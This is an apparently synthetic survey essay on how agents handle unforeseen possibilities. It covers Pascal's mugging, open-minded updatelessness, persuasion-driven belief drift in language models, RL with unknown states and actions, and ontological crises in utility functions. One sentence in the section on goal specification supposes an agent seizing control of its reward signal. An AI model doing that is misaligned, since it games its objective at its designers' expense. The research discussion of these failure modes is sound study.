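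The agent has this problem even if it never meets a mugger, because its space already contains hypotheses like the mugger's. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under a prior of this kind, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) concludes that an agent with an unbounded, computable utility function over its perceptions can't use expected utility to choose between policies. He lists a smaller hypothesis space as one remedy, but for an agent that expands its space, this would work only until someone mentioned one of the missing hypotheses.

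De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. The limit has to be low enough, though, because with a limit of 10^20 days the offer could still be worth 10,000 expected days.

A low limit also has a drawback. Suppose Pascal's utility from happy days approaches 1 million, as 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−days/1,000,000)). Once he has 10 million days ahead of him, extra days can add at most about 45 to his utility. He would therefore turn down any number of them if accepting meant an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of losing everything, because that risk would lower his expected utility by about 100. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this attitude "timid". The alternative is to be "reckless" and give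 up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something sufficiently enormous. They argue that recklessness conflicts with very plausible dominance principles and puts any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every finite payoff.

Another defense is *priors that fall as the stakes rise*. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits Robin Hanson with the "leverage penalty", which in its simplest form divides a hypothesis's prior by the number of people whose fate the agent would control if it were true. The reasoning is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. Combined with a simplicity prior, this works mathematically because the number of people cancels out, so each hypothesis contributes no more than its simplicity weight, and those weights add up to at most 1.

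Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make an agent dismiss such a hypothesis even when it is probable enough to act on. If 10^30 future lives did depend on the agent, it would need evidence as strong as correctly predicting 100 coin tosses to cancel the penalty. He also considered penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but worried that the agent might conclude that galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation.

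*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which requires the probability of an event times its utility to stay within some limit for all events. The axiom describes what a good defense has to achieve but not which priors would achieve it. The post also argues that the mugger's claim makes opposite hypotheses more likely too, for example that he is a demon who punishes people for giving in. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply, noting that if the opposing probabilities don't cancel exactly, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by the stakes, still outweighs everything else.

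The agent could also ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests this but concedes that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. A manipulator could make the agent overlook a danger by splitting it into many less likely possibilities. Suppose the agent ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 and faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of fire. If the manipulator describes a thousand ways for the fire to start, each with a probability of one in a million, the agent will ignore them all. To prevent this, the agent would have to add up the probabilities of similar outcomes before applying the cutoff.

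A low bound on utility seems the best of these defenses for an agent with a limited job. A server and its data are worth a limited amount to their owner, so the agent loses little by refusing to consider larger stakes. This argument is less convincing for an agent whose decisions really could affect very many people.

### Keeping a commitment made in ignorance

Threats and bargaining raise a different problem, because an agent can benefit from committing itself in advance. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looks best from its starting point and sticks to it, even if later observations make another action look better. This can protect it from threats, but it may commit before it has thought of something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that advanced AI systems could rush to commit first, while their awareness is still limited.

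Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). Alice plays against an opponent who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. Her payoff is 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If she commits to always daring, a normal opponent foresees this and swerves.

Then Alice sees her opponent dare and first realizes that some opponents are "crazy" and dare no matter what. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its commitment. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have given to crazy opponents at the outset and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If p is the prior for a crazy opponent, always daring has an expected payoff of −10p, while swerving when the opponent dares has a payoff of −1. Alice should therefore swerve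 if p is above 1/10.

An open-minded Alice with a prior of 1/20 keeps daring, whereas an agent that updated in the ordinary way would react to the opponent's move and always swerve, because −1 is better than −10.

But a normal opponent can exploit her if her prior probability that an opponent is crazy is above 1/10. He dares, which makes her think of crazy opponents, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal by the standards the agent has after becoming more aware and safe from this kind of exploitation. They also define a version that returns to the old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but an agent using that version crashes into crazy opponents. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

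In the comments on the LessWrong post *open minded updatelessness*, Dagon objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value against a rational opponent. Macé and colleagues reply that Alice gives up value only if she meets a normal opponent, and that her policy is still the best on average under the prior she now endorses. Dagon also suggests that Alice could include unknown opponents in her original estimate. Macé and colleagues agree that such a catch-all would help, but say it wouldn't tell her what to do once she had thought of the specific possibility.

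Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, raises a more troubling objection. If acting crazy makes other agents assign a higher prior to crazy opponents, then agents will compete to act crazy first, and the race starts again. Macé and colleagues answer that others then have an incentive to make an agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know from the start. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) later applies the open-minded approach to AI alignment.

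The reply works only if the agent sets its prior well. If Alice bases her prior on how common reckless drivers are, one opponent's performance should hardly change it. But if she divides her credence equally between "normal" and "crazy", anyone who dares once can raise p from 0 to 1/2, well above the 1/10 that makes her swerve.

### Persuasion and drift in language models

All these rules assume that the agent's credences change only when the rules require it. Recent experiments suggest that language models' stated beliefs are less stable than that.

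*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hateful language. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. Each model then read up to four rounds of arguments for the wrong answer, and the researchers asked the question again separately after each round. They define robustness as 100% minus the share of cases in which a model went from a right answer to a wrong one.

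| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

The larger Qwen model was less robust on average than the smaller one, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner. Further training on examples of failure raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. These are small or older models. The arguments they read were for false conclusions, so the results show how well the models resisted misinformation, not how they respond to someone who only raises real possibilities.

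*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) studies something closer to strategic disclosure. In its games, a model decides whether to convict after seeing evidence presented under prosecution or defense conditions. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct Bayesian beliefs, but every model deviated from Bayesian updating, even when the researchers told it to follow it.

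In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues tested stronger models on questions that often have no agreed answer. They asked each model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and asked again. In one experiment, pairs of models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model was only trying to persuade, and used information to do it, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%. Such large shifts make it hard to rely on a model's opinion after a long conversation, even though changing position on questions like these isn't necessarily a mistake.

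Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. After a debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%, so Claude's actions shifted more than its stated beliefs did. Stated beliefs tended to change early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on.

In another experiment, six models read about 51 political questions without anyone arguing with them. They either read texts that the researchers had selected, up to 80,000 words long, or looked for material on the same topics themselves. All six changed their stated positions less when they chose their own material. For Grok 4, the change was 27.2% with the researchers' texts and 10.8% with its own, and for GPT-5 it was 13.5% and 1.7%. We would expect this if selection by others matters, but the models may also have read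 different amounts of text in the two conditions. Their actions changed about as much in both conditions (23.3% and 24.7% for Grok 4, and 10.1% and 9.9% for GPT-5).

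## How do reinforcement learning agents cope with unknown states and actions?

To decide how to act when it finds the server in a condition it has never seen, the diagnostic agent needs some estimate of how good or bad that condition is. Researchers have studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An optimistic first estimate makes the agent explore, while a pessimistic one makes it cautious. Which works better depends largely on whether the agent can undo its mistakes.

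### Missing states and missing actions

Most work on reinforcement learning models the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the best policy:

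V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. The diagnostic agent's states could include "running" and "restarting", and its actions could include "replace the disk" and "test the memory".

An agent can learn the probabilities and rewards from experience, but standard methods give it complete lists of states and actions. If a state is missing from the list, the agent detects this when it reaches the state, because it has no value to look up. It gets no such signal when an action is missing. For example, if a computer repair agent's list doesn't include replacing the power supply, the agent picks the highest-valued repair on the list, and nothing in the calculation shows that an option is missing.

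### Searching for unknown actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) concentrates on missing actions. In its model, which dates from 2010, the agent knows it may be unaware of some actions and can look for them with an *explore* action. Exploring leaves the state unchanged and reveals a new action with probability D(j, t), where j is the number of actions left to find and t − 1 is the number of failed attempts so far.

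How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so D rises. A mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof has more reason each time to doubt that one exists, so D falls. If the agent tests random candidates from a finite set, D stays constant.

The agent can learn to behave almost optimally if

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞

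If this sum is finite and every term is below 1, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behavior when the missing action matters. This is because the chance of failing T times in a row is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t), which shrinks to 0 as T grows only if the sum is infinite.

| Chance of success on try t | Still nothing after 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
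| 1/10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |

In the last row, the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward that action would bring. In the first two rows, it eventually finds the action, and reasonably quickly. An agent can learn near-optimal behavior in polynomial time only if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, as summarized in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020). The sum of 1/(t + 1) grows just fast enough.

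The algorithm that achieves this, URMAX, extends an older one called RMAX. RMAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that always gives the maximum reward, so its plan either does well or takes it somewhere it can learn something. URMAX also explores in each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With 10 states and a 5% risk, that means 67 tries per state if the discovery probability D is always 1/10, and about 1,220 if D is 1/(t + 1) on the t-th try. URMAX works without being given the number of states or actions in advance.

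Rong and Halpern's group applied the model to a humanoid robot learning to walk. Most of the robot's possible movements would only make it fall, so they treated it as unaware of which ones are useful. The robot discovered forward and backward gaits, some inefficient and some quite unlike human walking.

In the model, the diagnostic agent has to know D, which is as hard to estimate as the chance of a surprise was for the introspective agent. Exploring also never changes the state, so it can't damage anything. That is realistic if exploring means thinking or running a simulation, but not if it means trying random repairs on a live server.

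### Learning new variables from an expert

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, replace the random search with advice from an expert. Their agent describes each state with a set of variables, such as whether it is raining, and learns which variables influence which others after each action. It can start out unaware of most variables and actions, and it discovers them in three ways:

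- If the agent has performed badly enough for long enough, the expert names a better action, which may be new to it.
- If the expert recommends opposite actions in two states that look identical to the agent, the agent asks for a variable that distinguishes them.
- If no combination of known variables explains the rewards, the agent asks for another variable that affects them.

For example, an engineer might approve a disk replacement on Monday but object to one on Tuesday, even though the symptoms are the same. The agent can then ask what differed and learn that the room was hotter on Tuesday.

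The agent now has to rebuild its model. Suppose it had credence 0.8 that restarts depend on load and 0.2 that they depend on nothing it knows. It adds a second version of each hypothesis, in which temperature also matters, and gives that version a fixed share of the hypothesis's old credence. If the share is 0.1, the credences become 0.72 for load alone, 0.08 for load and temperature, 0.18 for neither and 0.02 for temperature alone. This refinement keeps the old credences in their ratio of four to one, and Innes and Lascarides compare their approach to reverse Bayesianism.

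The retroactive variant of open-minded Bayesianism would re-score the old data, but that is difficult here because the agent never recorded the temperature. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) also assumes that an agent can't go back and observe a variable's past values. Innes and Lascarides considered estimating the missing values, but that would require repeated passes over the whole history. Their agent instead replaces its old counts with a small number of imaginary observations that reproduce its old estimates. In the tests, these had at most the weight of five real observations, so new data could soon override them. The agent doesn't change its estimates of each state's value until it has experience with the new variable.

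In the first test, a robot had to fetch coffee in a problem with 256 combinations of state and action. It started out knowing only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. The second test was a factory problem with 774,144 combinations, where the agent started with 4 of 14 actions and 1 of 14 variables. In both tests, the agent reached near-optimal behavior faster than a version that reset its model after every discovery, so keeping old knowledge helped, even in this compressed form.

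What the agent learned depended on how tolerant the expert was. A tolerant expert never mentioned that the coffee robot could fetch an umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without one. The guarantee of near-optimal behavior also assumes that the expert is cooperative, never wrong, and fully informed about the problem. A self-interested expert could easily exploit this agent, since it accepts every variable and action the expert mentions.

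### Starting a new state at the average

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that knows all its actions but may land in a state that isn't on its list. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, always starting from the same state, and can earn at most H per episode. For every known state it keeps an upper bound on the value, a figure that the true value should not exceed. The algorithm works as follows:

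1. Set the upper bound for every known state to H.
2. In a known state, take the action with the highest upper bound. In an unknown state, take the action with the highest average estimate over the known states.
3. After the episode, add any new states to the list. Start their estimates and upper bounds at the averages over the states already known.
4. Update the estimates for the actions just taken. Add a bonus to each action's estimate, equal to H if the agent has never tried it and smaller the more often it has.
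5. Lower a state's upper bound if the new figures justify it, but never raise it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per episode approaches 0. The first two terms are the same as for the algorithm they started from, which knows every state in advance. The third is the price of unawareness. They describe the result as comparable with the best existing bounds, but the third term is no larger than the first only if there are at least H × S actions. A problem with 100 states and 10 steps per episode would need 1,000 actions. With 5 actions, the third term is about 14 times the first.

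The proof needs the *homeland condition*, which is that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average of the known ones. The paper's example is a spacecraft leaving its home planet, where most of what lies outside is probably worse than home. The condition is much less plausible for the diagnostic agent. It usually sees failing servers, so the average value of its known states is low, and a state it hasn't seen could easily be better.

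The condition is also stricter than it looks, because it has to hold again after each discovery. Suppose the known states are worth 8, 6 and 4, with an average of 6, and two unknown states are worth 5.5 and 1. Both unknown states satisfy the condition at first. If the agent finds the state worth 1 first, the average drops to 4.75, and the state worth 5.5 no longer satisfies the condition. Whether the guarantee applies can therefore depend on the order of discovery.

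Setting a new state's upper bound too low can do lasting harm because the agent never raises an upper bound. If the bound starts at 6 but the state is really worth 9, the agent will keep treating 6 as the state's maximum value, even after visits that return 9. The danger is greatest for states discovered late. Early on, all the upper bounds are near H, so their average is too, and the method is nearly as optimistic as RMAX.

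A second assumption is that every action in every state has some chance of leading to any other state. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a 5% risk of failure, that chance must be at least 0.4%. The agent will then probably visit every state within the first 100 episodes. But this assumption excludes the cases in which unknown states are most worrying, because the agent can neither avoid a dangerous state by acting carefully nor get stuck in one.

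Zhu and colleagues overlook the work on unknown actions and variables described above when they call the situation "completely untouched" in reinforcement learning and their model the first of its kind. They also overlook RMAX, which could already deal with newly discovered states in 2002. Their contribution is the averaging rule and its regret bound, which they support with proofs but no experiments in the main text.

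### Planning for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has credences over many models of the world. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined credence exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95, then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step it picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its credences, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does this if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

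Cohen and Hutter's agent can ask a mentor for help. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking for help approaches 0. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent will learn to choose heads more than half the time.

The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent wiping a customer's backups. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

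1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial credence in the true model. The proof compares that model with a "ruin" version, which is identical until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. The ratio of the agent's credence in the ruin version to its credence in the true model is c. Until E happens, both models predict the same data, so conditionalization can't change c. If β is high enough, the ruin version always remains among the models the agent plans for, so any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0.

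The necessary pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. A long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the agent's credence in the true model, and if that credence reached 0.9, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough. But the agent also considers models in which harmless events, such as the first use of a new brand of power supply, lead to ruin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves many good innovations to its mentor as well.

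The guarantee holds even if the designers can't describe or even recognize E, but the agent's hypothesis space must contain both the true model and the ruin version from the start. The "unknown unknowns" in the title are therefore unknown to the designers but already included in the agent's hypothesis space. Cohen and Hutter suggest a space containing essentially every computable model, which makes the assumption mild but the calculation intractable, as with Solomonoff's prior.

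*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same idea to agents that seek reward while staying close to an imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator is rarely confident enough to rule out strange actions completely, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit. A pessimistic imitator replaces the rule "don't do anything you know I would never do" with the stricter "don't do anything I might never do".

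### One discovery, three starting values

Suppose the diagnostic agent knows three operating modes for a server, worth 8, 6 and 4 per episode out of a possible 10. It accidentally discovers a fourth, in which the server runs on reduced power. An optimistic agent initially values the new mode at 10, an averaging agent at 6 and a pessimistic one at 0. The table shows what each agent does the next time it can choose between the new mode and one known alternative, leaving out exploration bonuses and mentors.

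| Starting value of the new mode | If the alternative is worth 8 | If the alternative is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: 10 | tries the new mode | tries the new mode |
| Average: 6 | keeps the alternative | tries the new mode |
| Pessimistic: 0 | keeps the alternative | keeps the alternative |

Now suppose the alternative is worth 8, 100 episodes remain, and the new mode is worth either 9 or 1. If it is worth 9, trying it gains 1 in each episode, or 100 in all. If it is worth 1, the agent loses 7 once and switches back. So trying it is worthwhile if the chance that it is worth 9 is above 7/107, or about 7%. The optimist can be right to try it even if new modes are usually worse than average.

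If the bad version of the new mode instead destroys the server, the agent loses 8 in each of the 100 episodes, and trying the mode is worthwhile only if the chance that it is good is above 800/900, or about 89%. The averaging agent's 6 is the same in both cases, because the average value of the old modes doesn't depend on whether the agent could recover from the new one.

If a mistake could be permanent, it is better for an agent to ask first, but asking has limits. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general any algorithm must either keep asking its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach 0. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*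 (2025), the agent acts alone in states similar to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. The reduced-power mode would count as unfamiliar, so the agent would ask an engineer before using it.

### Agents in environments that change

Most experiments test whether an agent can recover when a familiar environment stops behaving as expected, which is slightly different from coping with unknown states and actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) compares three agents in small grid worlds whose rules change after 50,000 episodes. Two of them, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner, learn a model of the world, and the third, PPO, does not. When harmless lava became dangerous, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner recovered fully, but PPO never got back to its best performance. PPO was also the slowest to adapt when the conditions for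 opening a door changed. These results suggest that a model of the world helps an agent recover, perhaps because the agent can correct the part of the model that failed and plan again.

Language-model agents often have trouble with such changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that a model had already solved and, without telling the agents, changed something the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. Across seven models, average success fell from 84% to 53% on one set of tasks, from 64% to 38% on a second and from 56% to 40% on a third. Telling the agents what had changed recovered about 72% of the loss on the first set.

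The agents often noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok in only 47%. Weaker agents tended to repeat what had just failed. Practice with changed environments raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on changed tasks from 11% to 29%. The rate rose to 38% when the model also learned to label the purpose of each action, such as "diagnose" or "revise".

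In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), by Wang, Lai and colleagues, agents must discover a hidden rule that determines which of four actions is best in each case. Partway through, without warning, one factor in the rule is replaced by another and the effect of a second is reversed. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of eight models, with 67, and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Average scores were 6 points higher without the change and 9 points higher when agents received evidence they would otherwise have had to gather. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran the most tests, about 113 per episode, but scored 53.

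In both studies, the agents already had the concepts they needed. Language models can explain what a read-only folder is, and Wang and colleagues gave their agents the full list of possible factors and the four types of rule. The failures show that agents overlook possibilities they could easily describe, but not how they would deal with something they had no concept of.

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come closer to the second problem. An agent gets no instructions or stated objective and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OPINE-World* (2026) notes that later levels can introduce new objects or actions. Its agent follows its current model to a place where the model predicts something useful. The agent makes progress if the prediction is right, and otherwise learns about an error that matters for its goal. This optimistic method scored 78% in July 2026, when the leading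 system scored 85%. The method suits games, where a failed attempt usually wastes only some moves.

Optimism of this kind depends on the agent noticing when its predictions fail. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes its model of a game as a program and checks the program against what happens. In one game, a version without the checks assumed it could reuse refueling stations. It kept that assumption for 42 actions after the first observation that contradicted it, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

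## Do an agent's goals survive a change in its model of the world?

A reinforcement learning agent can recover from a poor first estimate of a new state's value, because the reward it collects there corrects the estimate. Other agents have a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state in their model, and they get no such correction. Suppose the diagnostic agent's utility function gives 10 to any state in which the disk and memory both work, and 0 to all others. When the agent adds the power supply to its model, a server with a working disk, working memory and no power scores 10. If the designers had instead listed a value for each state they knew of, the list would have no entry for the new state.

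de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies the ontological crises that occur when agents replace their *ontology*, the kinds of things and states in terms of which they model the world, and lose the terms in which their goals were stated. pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, in *Ontological Crisis*, compare such a crisis to a believer's loss of faith, which can make long-held goals seem obsolete or even senseless.

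Designers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. But designers usually care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent might get more reward by seizing control of the signal than by doing its job.

### Counting carbon atoms after discovering the nucleus

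Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, each atom is a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

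Then the agent discovers protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains no type-6 objects, so the function returns 0 for every future the new model describes. Suppose the agent has credence 0.999 in the new model and 0.001 in the old one. It can build a press that will make a thousand diamonds if the new model is right and none otherwise, or a device that will make one diamond if the old model is right and none otherwise. The press scores 0 and the device scores 0.001, so the agent builds the device.

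Expanding the hypothesis space has therefore achieved nothing. As Arbital points out, an agent whose utility is the same in every world of some kind makes the same choices as one with credence 0 in all of them. An agent that couldn't expand its space would also fail. It would explain its experimental results by supposing that a giant computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam, and it would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

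Common sense suggests redefining a carbon atom as a six-proton nucleus together with its electrons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and has no general formula for it. The agent still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, a difference the old model couldn't represent. People face a similar question about chimpanzees. The concept of a person worked well for whole human minds, but chimpanzees have some parts of such a mind and lack others. How people define "person" in terms of those parts also determines how much chimpanzees matter.

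An agent could face this problem long before it discovers new physics, for example when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Critics commenting on the page argue that the problem arises largely because the goal is written directly into a fixed model. They say an agent that had learned what "diamond" means could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. The objection is fair, since nobody would specify a complicated goal by hand in terms of type numbers. But the designers would still need to know that the learning process would extend the concept as they wanted.

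### Matching states that behave alike

de Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function automatically. In his models, the agent acts, the world moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each move between states after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one. A map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state inherits its value from them:

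U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state)

To find φ, he also introduces a map ψ from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that best allows each model to stand in for the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ there, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and for observations. So the agent minimizes

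Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first.

In his example, an agent believes that its corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from random starting points found several solutions, and the table shows the best of ten runs. The last column is an added variation.

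| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end of the old corridor becomes the right end of the new one, as most people would expect. The second square is harder to translate because the designer may have wanted the agent either one step from the left end, which is still square 2, or a third of the way along, which now falls between squares 2 and 3. Both readings fit the old corridor, and the method has no information about which is right.

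After translation from one model to the other and back, an agent that starts in the middle square of the new corridor returns to it with a probability of only 0.28. De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original state holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle.

The method has a deeper limitation, because it compares only how states behave. Suppose the server's model contains two states, "the customer data are private" and "an intruder has copied the data". If they produce the same observations and respond the same way to every action, swapping them leaves the sum above unchanged. The translation could then give each state the other's value, although the owner cares about the difference.

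Each new value is also a weighted average of old ones, so no new state can have a higher value than the best old state or a lower value than the worst. If the worst state in the old model was a failed disk worth 0, the method can't assign a lower value to a fire in the server room. The method also has no test for whether the goal still makes sense. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a system that has to find someone's sister and then learns that there is no sister.

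de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors. He suggests that in practice a programmer could specify a family of ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. That would work for models the programmer had foreseen, but this agent's difficulty begins with the ones nobody foresaw.

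### Keeping the old expected value

One might hope that a consistency requirement could do what the matching can't. Suppose an old state worth 10 splits into two versions, with conditional credences of 1/4 and 3/4. It seems reasonable to require that the average value stay at 10, or in other words that

1/4 × u₁ + 3/4 × u₂ = 10

Values of 10 and 10 satisfy this, but so do 40 and 0, or −50 and 30. The choice between these pairs matters once the agent can influence which version occurs. Suppose it can guarantee the first version by giving up 5 units of value. With values of 10 and 10, it would end up with 5 instead of 10, so it refuses. With 40 and 0, it would end up with 35, so it accepts. With −50 and 30, it would give up value to prevent the first version.

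If every new state matches only the old state it came from, de Blanc's formula always gives 10 and 10, which treats every new distinction as irrelevant to the goal. This default is sensible for the color of the server's case but bad for whether an intruder has copied the data.

### Discoveries that change what someone values

Economists usually assume that awareness growth doesn't change preferences over familiar outcomes, as Karni and Vierø do in their axioms. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson defend the related principle that if you predict that your awareness will grow and nothing else about you will change, you shouldn't predict that your ranking of two options will change.

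Suppose you now prefer going to the beach to staying home, but you predict that you will prefer staying home once you learn what some unknown kind of weather is. You should then be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying home, which means paying to act on less information. Paying to restrict yourself can be sensible when you know something now that you may later forget. For example, a man with toddlers might have a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights. But that reason doesn't apply to the beach case, because you will know more later.

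The principle restricts what an agent predicts about its preferences, not how it responds to a particular discovery. It also sets aside experiences that change a person's fundamental values, the subject of the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have known otherwise and changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. If you can't know what parenthood will be like, you seem unable to give it a value, and if it will change what you want, it is unclear whether your current or future values should count.

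Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply that you don't always need to know what an experience is like to have a good reason to choose it. For example, if everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys the experience but can't describe it, you have a good reason to look. Paul answers that major personal choices should rest on values you have assigned yourself, not on other people's reports.

Steele and Stefánsson treat Paul's cases as awareness growth. The prospective parent can't list the experiences she might have, let alone know which one she will have. She can still ask how someone just like her, but more aware, would judge the outcome. Earlier decisions of the same kind provide some evidence. In career changes, for instance, surprises may be moderately good or moderately bad. For interventions in the environment, the economists Grant and Quiggin suggest assuming the worst about surprises. If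 an experience might also corrupt her values, she should defer only to more enlightened future selves.

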